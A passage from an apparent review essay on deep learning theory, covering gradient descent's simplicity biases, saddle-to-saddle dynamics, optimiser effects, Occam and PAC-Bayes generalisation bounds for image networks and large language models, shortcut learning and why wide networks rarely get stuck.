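Every norm grows in this example, so gradient descent does not, in general, minimise any norm. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank better describes what it minimises, and they found a similar tendency in experiments with one class of nonlinear networks. However, *Implicit Regularization in Hierarchical Tensor Factorization and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) notes that theorists have proved exact rank minimisation only under certain technical conditions. Low rank is also only one kind of simplicity,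 since the solution in this example fills a gap in a table of zeros and ones with an enormous number.

### Wide margins and low frequencies

Classifiers have a different bias because their usual loss never reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit, while their direction converges.

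The examples nearest to the boundary between the classes determine that direction. A correctly classified example with a score of $m$ adds roughly $e^{-m}$ to the loss, so an example with a score of 5 adds about 150 times as much as one with a score of 10. After the weights double, the scores are 10 and 20, and the nearer example adds about 22,000 times as much. Eventually the nearest examples determine almost every step, and the boundary turns until its distance from them is as large as possible. Theorists call this the maximum-margin solution.

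The proofs assume that some boundary separates the classes perfectly, and the result holds in the limit of infinite training. Arora and colleagues point out that for linear networks with a single output, the bias towards a maximum margin is the same at any depth, unlike in matrix completion, where the network has many outputs and depth matters a great deal. Simon and colleagues cite extensions to homogeneous nonlinear networks, such as simple ReLU networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor.

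Networks also tend to learn the low-frequency parts of a function first, meaning the parts that change slowly as the input changes. The theory is clearest for extremely wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Such a network learns as if it were adding up a fixed set of patterns, and the error in each pattern shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is training time and $\lambda$ is how fast the network learns that pattern. If a smooth pattern has $\lambda=1$ and a rapidly fluctuating one has $\lambda=0.01$, removing 90% of the error takes 2.3 units of time for the first and 230 for the second.

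These rates come from the untrained network. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that common architectures strongly favour simple patterns. In this setting, the architecture's existing preference determines the order in which gradient descent learns patterns. Like the other results on extremely wide networks, this one leaves out feature learning.

### From saddle to saddle

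When training starts from small weights, the loss often stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly, and then levels off again. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) attributes these plateaus to saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

One can prove that whenever a narrow network has a point of zero gradient, any wider network of the same design has one that computes the same function. Copying a unit and dividing its outgoing weight between the original and the copy produces such a point. For example, a network of 100 units has a point of zero gradient where it computes the best function that one unit can compute. This point is usually a saddle, because the other units could still improve on that function.

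Gradient flow also preserves certain patterns in the weights. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In many designs, a unit whose weights are all zero stays at zero. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one for a long time. Training moves it near a saddle where it uses few effective units, then towards the next saddle along a path where it uses one or a few more.

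Zhang, Saxe and Latham measure simplicity by the number of effective units. This is the rank for linear networks, the number of kinks in the function for ReLU networks, the number of filters for convolutional networks, and the number of attention heads for attention layers. An attention head is a unit that determines which parts of a text to combine.

Something has to make the units or modes grow at different speeds. In linear networks, the data do this, because the modes for strong patterns grow before those for weak ones. In a simplified attention layer, the random initial weights do it. The growth of a weight $v$ in this layer resembles $dv/dt=v^2$, so larger weights grow disproportionately faster. If two weights start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is only 0.083 when the first reaches 1. The network therefore learns one head at a time, even if all the patterns in the data are equally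 strong.

Simulations confirmed predictions that follow from this difference. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in simplified attention. Adding units hardly changed the learning curve of a linear network, but adding heads made simplified attention learn faster.

The results about resting points and preserved patterns apply to deep networks, but the analysis of training speeds covers only two-layer networks. It also assumes gradient flow and that training starts near one of the simple configurations, usually with small weights. Even then, tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, because they quickly develop weights of rank one but gradient flow does not keep them in that form. Many other proofs of simplicity bias restrict the data. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable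 Data* (2024) avoids those restrictions, but its theorems do not identify exactly which features a network learns.

A result for deeper networks supports part of this account. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) proved that in the best direction for leaving the first saddle, the strongest mode of layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other. This guaranteed ratio is modest, reaching two only at layer 16.

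Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, found a case where the first step is less simple. When deep networks with smooth activations and a single output were given a target made up of several features, they left the first saddle in a single escape, learning a fixed mixture of all the features. The escape time depended on how many layers had small initial weights. Reducing those weights from 0.1 to 0.01 roughly doubles the escape time if there are two such layers, but multiplies it by about 100 if there are four.

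Larger initial weights can remove the stages. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 ReLU units to imitate one with three. When they scaled the larger network's output down, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that mattered. When they scaled the output up, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. The architecture and task were the same in both cases, so the scale determined whether gradient descent found the simple structure.

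### Large steps and the limit on sharpness

Most of these theorems assume very small steps, but engineers often use steps large enough to create their own bias. Suppose the learning rate is $\eta$ and the slope of a valley increases at a constant rate $h$, called its curvature. Each step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta h$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights jump across the valley but end up closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and each jump takes them further away. The weights approach the bottom only if the curvature is below $2/\eta$, which is 20 here.

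Sharpness is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained several networks on CIFAR-10, using all the training images at every step. Sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there, at the so-called edge of stability. The loss kept falling over the long run, although the simple calculation suggests that training should break down.

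Training doesn't break down because real valleys change shape along their length. If the walls are less steep further along, weights that bounce between them are also pulled slightly downhill towards that wider part. Larger bounces strengthen this pull, which moves the weights along until the valley is wide enough for the bounces to shrink again. Simon and colleagues report that gradient flow with an added penalty on curvature closely predicts the path of several optimisers when they use all the data at each step. Making the learning rate ten times larger lowers the limit on sharpness to a tenth of its previous value. Researchers have also found that smaller batches strengthen the pressure towards flat regions, although the theory of training with random batches is less complete.

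Flat solutions do not require precise weights, but they are not necessarily simple, because the same function can be flat or sharp depending on the weights that produce it. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $ab$ and must learn to output 1 when the input is 1. The settings $a=b=1$ and $a=10,\,b=0.1$ compute the same function, but for the loss $(ab-1)^2$ their sharpness is 4 and about 200, respectively. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first setting but not at the second, so the large step selects flatter weights without changing the model's predictions.

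*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the function instead. The researchers fit a polynomial to the network's outputs along a path between two data points. The effective degree is the average degree of the polynomial's terms, weighted by the size of their coefficients. If a term of degree 1 has a coefficient of 0.9 and a term of degree 5 has one of 0.1, the effective degree is 1.4. The researchers also use a version that does not divide by the total size of the coefficients. They average the results over many pairs of points. The measure depends only on the network's outputs, so rearranging the weights without changing the function does not affect the result.

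They compared 27 ways of training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. The effective degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy, and it outperformed both of their measures of sharpness. For one group of fine-tuned image models, flatter solutions had larger gaps, while a lower effective degree still went with a smaller gap. These are correlations, and for each measure they reported the version that worked best. But they also trained networks with a penalty on high-degree terms, which improved generalisation on images, text and reinforcement learning. That is better evidence that this kind of simplicity helps, at least on the tasks they tried.

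### What changes with the optimiser

If the order of learning comes from gradient descent, a different optimiser should be able to change it. Adam, long the default for training large networks, adjusts the step size of each parameter using its recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model, works on whole weight matrices. It splits each update into modes and gives them all about the same strength.

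*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses a simplified version of Muon on two-layer linear networks. Ordinary gradient descent learns a mode of strength $s$ in time roughly proportional to $1/s$, so it learns a mode of strength 4 about four times as fast as one of strength 1. Simplified Muon takes time proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. It increases all modes at the same speed, so it finishes the mode of strength 1 in half the time it takes to finish the mode of strength 4. It is faster overall because it also avoids the saddles.

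They then tested whether this difference affects what a network learns. In one task, a linear network received a number from 1 to 4 from one of seven input sources, each with its own code, and had to produce the matching answer through one of seven output channels. The rule was the same for all 49 combinations of source and channel, but training covered only 14 of them. Networks trained with SGD also gave the right answers for combinations left out of training, and their shared layer had an approximate rank of 4, the lowest that could solve the task. Networks trained with simplified Muon reached the same near-zero training loss but memorised the combinations separately.

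A small transformer showed a similar difference. It learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On steps of −2, which were missing from the training data, the version trained with SGD did almost as well as on steps of 2, while the version trained with full Muon did badly.

Learning strong patterns first can also hurt. Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to handwritten digits, in a position that revealed the answer, and then tested the networks without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on the digit for longer and reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon or Adam. When they made the pixel brighter, it became the stronger pattern, and Muon did better than SGD. Which optimiser is better therefore depends on whether the useful pattern is the stronger one, which helps explain why earlier studies concluded that SGD's simplicity bias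 makes it more vulnerable to misleading clues.

These are small tasks designed to expose a difference, and the evidence on Adam is especially limited. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain SGD, because training becomes unstable. Large language models are therefore trained with other optimisers. This counts against explaining general abilities mainly by the strict order in which plain gradient descent learns patterns, although other optimisers may also have simplicity biases. Comparing language models at equal loss would test this more directly.

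### Many shallow rules instead of one short program

Even plain SGD follows whatever lowers the loss now, rather than searching for the shortest program that fits the data. The essay *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that this favours a collection of rough rules, each useful by itself, over a more elegant method that works only once all its parts are in place.

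A guessing game illustrates the difference between the shortest solution and the easiest one to find. Suppose one solution consists of two rules, each of which needs 10 yes-or-no settings to be right, and each rule lowers the loss without the other. A learner can find them separately by trying at most $2^{10}+2^{10}=2{,}048$ combinations. A shorter solution needs only 15 settings, but it does nothing until all of them are right, so finding it may take as many as $2^{15}=32{,}768$ tries. A learner that preferred short programs would choose the second solution, but a greedy learner will probably find the first. Gradient descent doesn't guess at random, but it too needs a slope to follow, and a solution that works only when complete may not provide one.

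The essay's experiments fit this argument. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern, either of which was enough to identify the class, and the two tasks were about equally complex. The network learned both at similar rates instead of stopping after one. This redundancy lowers the loss. If each rule classifies 90% of the images with certainty and guesses on the rest, and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1%, so removing either rule would raise the loss.

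*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports that several kinds of networks relied entirely on one simple feature of their training data, even though the more complex features also predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling the complex ones had no effect. This result is compatible with the previous finding. Once a network has learned a perfect simple rule, almost no error remains to drive the learning of a complex one, but when two imperfect rules are equally easy to learn, learning both reduces the error more than learning either alone.

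The greedy account does not explain every result. If the search were purely greedy, a network learning modular addition (arithmetic on a clock face) should form its circuits one by one at random times, but in the essay's experiment they often formed in pairs or threes. The researchers have no firm explanation, although Rawal and DeWeese's result shows that several features can emerge together in at least one setting.

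A preference for shallow rules does not limit a network to shallow abilities. As the essay points out, new rules can use the outputs of earlier ones, and repeating this could build a long chain of reasoning from steps that were each easy to learn. Each step would have to lower the loss when the network learned it, so the tasks a network can learn would depend on whether the data offer useful intermediate steps.

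## Whether simplicity guarantees good prediction

A function can be simple, fit all the training data and still be wrong. If a coffee and a roll cost 4 euros together, a simple guess is that each costs 2 euros, but the café may charge 3 euros for the coffee and 1 for the roll. Random weights and gradient descent both favour simple functions, but explaining why networks predict well also requires a reason to expect simple functions to be right about new data. One theorem provides part of that reason, and researchers disagree about how much of it.

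### The Occam bound

Suppose someone first chooses a classifier and then tests it on $n$ independent examples from the same source as future cases. Let $R$ be its true error and $\hat R$ its error on the examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that $R$ exceeds $\hat R$ by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With 50,000 examples, the chance that the true error is at least one percentage point higher than the measured error is at most 1 in 22,000.

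Training works in the opposite order. It uses the examples to pick a function that does well on them, and that function may do well by luck. A guarantee therefore has to cover every function that training could have returned. Wilson gives a short proof that divides up the risk of being misled. Let $\delta$ be the total risk, say 1%. Each function $h$ gets a share $P(h)\,\delta$, where the weights $P(h)$ add up to at most 1 and nobody may adjust them after seeing the data. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}=P(h)\,\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin that $h$ needs:

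$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

The chance that any function at all exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares, which is no more than $\delta$.

Simplicity comes in through the weights. Give every function a binary codeword, making sure that no codeword is the beginning of another, and give a function with a codeword of $K$ bits the weight $2^{-K}$. These weights add up to at most 1, because $2^{-K}$ is the chance that a run of coin flips starts with that codeword, and a run can start with only one of them. The result is the Occam bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every function satisfies

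$$R\le\hat R+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

Nobody can compute the shortest possible codeword, but any codeword gives a valid bound, so we can use the size of a compressed file instead. Wilson recommends training a network with any optimiser, measuring its training error and compressed file size, and putting both into the formula.

If a classifier fits all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and compresses to 5,000 bits, then with 99% confidence it is wrong on at most 18.6% of new photographs. A classifier that has memorised random labels cannot be compressed that far. With ten classes, each label takes about 3.3 bits, so $K$ is at least about 166,000 and the bound on its error rate is 107%, which rules nothing out. More examples don't help, because each adds another 3.3 bits to $K$. The bound therefore distinguishes the two runs of the random-label experiment, which the network's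 capacity could not do.

Useful bounds require extreme compression, though. The 1.65 million weights of the network in that experiment take up 53 million bits at ordinary precision, which gives an error bound of about 1,900%. To guarantee an error below 10%, a classifier that fits all 50,000 photographs would have to be compressed to 1,436 bits, or about 180 characters of text. Wilson cites a bound that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with 95% confidence. The researchers obtained it by letting training vary only a small number of random combinations of the weights.

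PAC-Bayes bounds need fewer bits because they describe a whole collection of good solutions instead of a single one. The number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the collection narrows down the original distribution $P$. If random parameters fit the entire training set with probability $2^{-1000}$, narrowing $P$ down to the functions that fit takes 1,000 bits, however many bits it would take to write out any one network. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* uses a bound of this type to turn the bias of random networks into a guarantee about error. The more likely random weights are to fit the data, the lower the bound on the error.

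### Few functions or simple functions

In August 2026, Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that explanations based on simplicity skip a step. They point out that the classical theorems are about simple classes of functions, meaning classes with limited capacity, whether or not the functions in them are simple.

The proof of the Occam bound illustrates this. Suppose an engineer picks 1,000 functions before seeing any data, each so irregular that describing it takes a million bits. If each function has a weight of 1/1,000, the margin on 50,000 examples is only about 1 percentage point. The guarantee is strong because there are few functions, regardless of how complex they are. Conversely, the functions $\sin(\alpha x)$ have a single parameter but infinite capacity, because on suitable inputs some value of $\alpha$ will reproduce any pattern of labels.

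The newer accounts call a preference for smooth functions or small weights a preference for simplicity, and conclude that it makes networks predict well. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports this conclusion for individual functions. In their view, the newer accounts rely on the name "simplicity" where earlier ones relied on a theorem.

The simplicity of a single function also depends on the language used to describe it, and a function with a short description in one language can have a long one in another. Wilson notes that translating between programming languages adds at most a few kilobytes to a description, which is negligible next to terabytes of data. The extra length matters a great deal for smaller datasets. With 50,000 examples, even a one-kilobyte description gives a margin of 24 percentage points.

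### Where Wilson and his critics disagree

Wilson argued in 2025 that the theorem thought to be missing had existed for decades. That theorem, the Occam bound, applies to a single trained network with fixed weights, and it tightens as the network's description gets shorter. The prior $P$ doesn't have to match the world, because a bad choice loosens the bound without making it false.

He also gives evidence that the soft preference he recommends works better than a strict limit on what a model can express. On three problems and many sizes of training set, his penalised 15th-order polynomial did at least as well as both an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial and a second-order one. In work on molecules that he cites, a mild preference for predictions that don't change under rotation did about as well as building that rule into the model. It did much better when the symmetry was only approximate.

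The kind of preference matters, however. Wilson describes a well-known textbook example in which Bayesian model comparison favours polynomials of intermediate order, and he traces this to a prior that treats all the coefficients alike. A prior that expects smaller coefficients on higher-order terms is also a soft preference, but it suits the data, and with it the same method could favour a polynomial of any order.

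Sterkenburg and colleagues give two replies to the compression bounds. First, the bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have short codewords, which is an assumption about the problem. Second, they see Wilson's theorem as a version of a classical method that trades some accuracy on the training data for simplicity, whereas a network that fits its data perfectly makes no such trade.

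Both sides accept the theorem and agree that success depends on structure in the data, but they disagree about what the theorem explains. Wilson has the stronger case on why a particular trained network can be trusted. Its training error and compressed size can be measured, and the bound then needs only one assumption about the world, that new cases come from the same source as the training data. His critics have the stronger case on why training finds a function that is both short and accurate. The bound is also only an upper limit on error, so it doesn't show that the shorter of two functions that fit equally well will predict better.

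Suppose there are two classes and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, a network that fits every label has a training error of zero but must get at least 10% of new labels wrong, so no amount of data can close the gap. The Occam bound can never fall below 40%, even if the network's actual error is close to the minimum of 10%, because recording which labels are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per example. Wilson says that such bounds describe how networks can fit noise and still predict well. In this example, the bound rules out pure guessing but leaves most of the network's success unexplained.

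### Guarantees for large language models

These bounds are harder to apply to language models because the words in a document depend on each other, and because the loss has no upper limit when a model can give almost zero probability to the word that comes next. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples and mixed a little random guessing into every prediction to give the loss an upper limit.

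The model had the design of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, but training could adjust only a much smaller set of numbers, which a fixed random rule expanded into changes to the weights. Those numbers and the random seed are enough to reconstruct the model. Its loss was guaranteed to be at most 12.12 bits per token (a word or part of a word), compared with 15.62 for random guessing. For an ordinary GPT-2 the bound was 70.76 bits, which is useless because it is far above random guessing. But the compression made the model much worse at prediction. Its loss on unseen text was 10.53 bits, against 4.35 for the ordinary GPT-2, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences, so the guarantee covered a model too poor for practical use.

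A year later, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted individual tokens instead of documents. This gave them far more examples, so the models needed less compression, and they could use Meta's LLaMA2 models with no change except rounding each weight to about 2 bits. Using 1.2 trillion tokens of text, they guaranteed that the version with 7 billion parameters predicts the wrong next token at most 47.5% of the time, and the version with 70 billion at most 58.3%. The larger model fits the text better, but its limit is higher because the Occam formula adds roughly 20 percentage points for it and only 6 for the smaller model.

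The guarantee reflects more than the frequencies of words and word pairs. Lotfi and colleagues obtained a bound of 7.6 bits for a compressed GPT-2 with a context of 1,024 previous tokens. The best bound for a table of token statistics was 10.5 bits, and the bound rose to 22.4 bits when the table covered four previous tokens, because the table became so large. They also trained models on number sequences, then rounded the weights more and more coarsely. Recall of random sequences fell much faster than recall of sequences that followed a rule, as expected if rules take fewer bits to store.

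When we count tokens, the guarantee covers fresh draws of the token that follows each context in the training text, but it doesn't directly cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues answer that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so a model cannot do well on fresh draws by memorising. They also found that an estimate of the quantity that their guarantee bounds closely tracked how well GPT-2 models of different sizes did on other tasks.

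Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the result for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. Unlike the image networks in the random-label experiment, these models have fewer parameters than training tokens. At 3 bits per parameter, the model takes up 0.15 bits per training token. In their worked example, the loss on fresh tokens exceeds the training loss by at most 1.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Of this, 1.2 nats come from the model's size, about 0.5 from the step that limits the loss, and the rest mostly from rounding the weights.

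The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, equivalent to choosing among roughly 7 equally likely tokens. The bound limits the test loss to 3.8 nats, or about 45 tokens, whereas random guessing means choosing among 50,000. So the bound rules out mere memorisation of the training text. But the real gap between training and test loss is usually tiny for such models, far below the 1.8 nats the bound allows.

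On the Pythia models, a family with public training data, the bound improved with size, but only its smaller terms shrank and the two largest stayed the same. Finzi and colleagues therefore estimated how much information a model absorbs from the area between its training loss curve and its final loss. This estimate grew only with about the square root of the number of parameters, so larger models absorbed less information per token. The resulting bound is weaker than the first at the sizes they tested. If the trend holds, it would become stronger only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

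This estimate infers low complexity from the shape of the training loss curve. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why the curve has that shape. They also note that predicting single tokens well in training contexts is not the same as producing good text. A model that writes a long proof works from its own earlier output, which these guarantees don't cover. So far, compression bounds help explain why low loss carries over to similar text, but not why general abilities appear.

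### Why the bias has to suit the data

Suppose someone labelled photographs as frogs or trucks by flipping a coin for each. The next photograph is a frog in half of the labellings that agree with the training set and a truck in the other half. The core of the no-free-lunch theorem is that every learner would therefore be right about new photographs half the time on average, whether it favoured simple functions, complex ones or neither.

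When labels are random, the Occam bound still holds but is useless. Fewer than one in a million strings of coin flips can be compressed by more than 20 bits, so a short function that fits the labels almost never exists. A learner limited to short functions would have a high training error, which would reveal the problem. A network that can also memorise would fit the labels anyway, so its training error would not reveal it.

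Wilson responds that real tasks are not a random draw from all possible ones. He cites Goldblum and colleagues (2024), who found that neural networks, especially large transformers, favour outputs with low Kolmogorov complexity and that real data tend to have low complexity too. This match could explain why engineers have moved from separate designs for images, text and tables towards transformers for all three. Goldblum and colleagues also found that convolutional networks, though designed for images, have a bias that helps with tables.

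Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the match still needs explaining. The assumption that the world is simple is a very strong claim, and citing the success of machine learning as evidence for it would be circular if the claim is supposed to explain that success. People may also introduce simple patterns into data when they collect and sort it, which is plausible for a curated set of photographs but less so for text taken from the internet. The remaining option is to look for assumptions that hold in particular fields. Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that natural images have special statistical patterns that deep networks are well suited to exploit. If explanations of this kind succeed, simplicity would no longer be a general principle of learning, and researchers would have to establish which bias suits each field.

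According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney and colleagues found in a 2025 follow-up to their study of untrained networks that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables. This doesn't contradict Goldblum and colleagues, because a bias can make a network better than chance on tables without being the best bias for them.

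### When the simple rule is a shortcut

All of these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the training data. If most photographs of water birds show water, "water means water bird" is a short rule that predicts well on similar photographs, and the Occam bound applies to it in full. But the rule fails on a photograph of a duck on a lawn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* shows how strongly networks can favor such shortcuts. Its networks relied entirely on one simple feature, although more complex ones were just as informative.

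Whether a network takes the shortcut may depend on how much data it has. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to send the training labels in as few bits as possible. The sender first describes a model and then supplies whatever information the model leaves out. For $N$ examples the total is

$$J=L+N\ell,$$

where $L$ is the length of the model's description and $\ell$ is the average number of bits still needed per label. As in the free-energy formula, the cheapest choice changes from a crude rule to a complex but accurate one as $N$ grows.

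They tested this with a small network that had to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. The shape of the digit determined the label, and its colour agreed with the label 75% of the time. Each label therefore takes about 0.81 bits to specify if only the colour is known, and none if the shape is known. If the shape rule took 2,000 more bits to describe than the colour rule, it would give the shorter total description, counting both the rule and the labels, after about 2,500 examples. As this predicts, the networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more.

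More data can also make a network less reliable. In a second version of the experiment, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so that shape could predict at most 85% of them. They also added a strip of pixels to each image that showed how to read the colour, so that the strip and colour together predicted every label. To use the strip, a network had to memorise 100 arbitrary patterns. Networks trained on a moderate amount of data relied on the shape. Those trained on more data used the strips instead, a complex shortcut that would not work on images from any other source.

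Across many variations of the two tasks, the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones. This close match is less surprising given how Marty and colleagues measured description length. They trained networks on one feature at a time and added up the extra loss before each network had mastered it, so a "simple" feature is by definition one that the network learns from few examples. The results show that learning speed and accuracy on separate features predict which one a network will use when several are available, but not that an independent measure of simplicity, such as program length, would predict the same. Real networks also shifted gradually from one feature to another, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

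Marty and colleagues suggest that the same reasoning explains a benefit of pretraining. A pretrained model already contains much structure, so a complex but reliable rule takes fewer additional bits to describe and becomes worthwhile after fewer examples. They have not tested this idea, and their experiments used only small networks trained from random weights.

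## Why training very wide networks rarely gets stuck

A preference for simple solutions matters only if training reaches a low loss. Gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero, even if much better settings exist elsewhere, but in very wide networks it seldom stops before the loss is low. The usual explanation, that at least one of billions of directions must lead downhill, has a roughly correct conclusion for wide networks but rests on a wrong calculation.

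### The coin-flip argument

At a point of zero gradient in a space of $n$ parameters, the curvatures along $n$ perpendicular directions describe the surface nearby. If all of them are positive, the point is a local minimum. If some are negative, it is a saddle, and gradient descent can leave it. Suppose each curvature is independently positive or negative with equal chance. Then the probability that all $n$ are positive is $2^{-n}$, which is less than 1 in $10^{30}$ for 100 parameters. Under this assumption, a model with billions of parameters would have practically no local minima.

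But the curvatures depend on one another, unlike coin flips. Dean and Majumdar (2008), in *Extreme Value Statistics of Eigenvalues of Gaussian Random Matrices*, calculated what happens when the second derivatives of the surface are random numbers from a bell curve. The resulting curvatures repel one another, so they spread out on both sides of zero. For one, two and three parameters, the chance that all are positive is 0.5, 0.146 and 0.025, compared with 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 for coin flips. For large $n$ it falls roughly as $e^{-0.27n^2}$, far faster than $2^{-n}$. However, they also note that at the zero-gradient points of a random surface, the chance falls only as $e^{-\psi n}$ for some constant $\psi$, which makes minima much more common.

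So the answer depends on what one assumes to be random, and the loss of a real network is not random. If the model of café prices is extended to a menu of a million items, its squared error still never curves downwards in any direction, so every point of zero gradient is a global minimum. The coin-flip argument gives such a point a probability of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, so we can infer very little from the number of directions alone.

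### Saddles high up, minima near the bottom

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) makes a better argument, in which the share of downhill directions at points of zero gradient depends on the loss. It draws on a result by the physicists Bray and Dean about random surfaces in many dimensions. At points with a high loss, the curvatures are spread widely and extend well below zero. At lower losses the whole distribution shifts upwards, and at the global minimum all of it lies above zero. Points of zero gradient with a high loss are therefore almost always saddles, and almost all minima have a loss close to that of the global minimum.

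Dauphin and colleagues tested this on a small network with one hidden layer, using shrunken images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Among the points they found, those with higher loss did have a larger share of downhill directions. Many curvatures were also close to zero, which makes saddles slow to leave. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of −0.01, each step increases the distance from the saddle by only 0.1%, so a tiny displacement takes about 6,900 steps to grow a thousandfold. During that time, the network can look stuck in a minimum.

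These points may not have been saddles. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that the search methods behind such measurements can stop on a steady slope, where the gradient is not zero but hardly changes along its own direction. In their two-variable example, which has only one point of zero gradient, some searches ended where the slope was still about 3.3. Their searches on a neural network often reached such regions, but the results showed much the same relation between loss and downhill directions as the earlier measurements. The relation may well hold for true saddles and minima, but the early measurements do not establish it.

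Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the same picture from the network itself. They simplified a ReLU network until its loss matched the energy of a spin glass, a physics model of a magnet with randomly conflicting forces. In this model, the low-loss points where the gradient is zero lie in a band of loss values just above the global minimum, and the number of local minima outside the band falls exponentially as the network grows.

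The simplifications are drastic. In a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, 10,000 paths lead from each input to the output. All of them carry the same input value, but the model treats the values as independent random numbers. It also makes every path equally likely to be active, whatever the input. Choromanska and colleagues called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) states that they do not hold. Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether anyone could drop some of them. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) partly answered this by proving that every local minimum of a deep nonlinear network is a global one, but the proof still needs an independence assumption.

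Simulations support the difference between small and large systems. Sagun, Güney and colleagues (2014), in *Explorations on High Dimensional Landscapes*, ran gradient descent on spin glasses 5,000 times for each size. Small systems got stuck at widely varying energies, while large ones nearly always ended in a narrow band about 1.5% above the lowest possible energy. They then trained student networks to imitate a teacher network on handwritten digits. Students at least as large as the teacher could have copied it exactly, but SGD stalled at about the same small loss in all of them, even with 1,200 units in each hidden layer.

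### How splitting a unit opens a way out

A firmer argument needs no random surfaces. It compares a network with a slightly wider one, and most of it is algebra.

Suppose training has brought a network with one hidden layer to a local minimum where the loss is still above zero. One of its units multiplies the input $x$ by a weight $w$, applies a smooth function $\sigma$, and multiplies the result by an output weight $a$. Now replace this unit with two copies that have the same input weight and share the output weight:

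$$\gamma a\,\sigma(wx)+(1-\gamma)a\,\sigma(wx)=a\,\sigma(wx).$$

The network computes the same function for every value of $\gamma$. For example, an output weight of 6 can be split into 3 and 3, or into 12 and −6. The single minimum therefore becomes a line of weight settings with the same loss.

The gradient is zero everywhere on this line. The slope of the loss with respect to each copy's output weight equals the original unit's slope, which is zero. The slope with respect to each copy's input weight is the original slope times $\gamma$ or $1-\gamma$, so it is also zero.

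What the wider network can do, and the narrower one could not, is move the two copies apart. Change the first input weight by $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ and the second by $-\gamma\varepsilon$. To first order, their effects on the output cancel. The second-order effects do not, and if the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, it changes by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\gamma(1-\gamma)\,h\,\varepsilon^2,\qquad h=a\sum_i e_i\,\sigma''(wx_i)\,x_i^2,$$

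where $e_i$ is the prediction minus the target on example $i$, and $\sigma''$ is the curvature of $\sigma$. If $h$ is negative, an even split makes $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ equal to ¼, and the loss falls as the copies separate. If $h$ is positive, an even split offers no way down, but a split with $\gamma=2$ makes the factor −2, and the loss falls there. Part of the line therefore consists of saddles in either case. If every error is zero, $h$ is zero too, so a perfect solution gains no way down from splitting and needs none.

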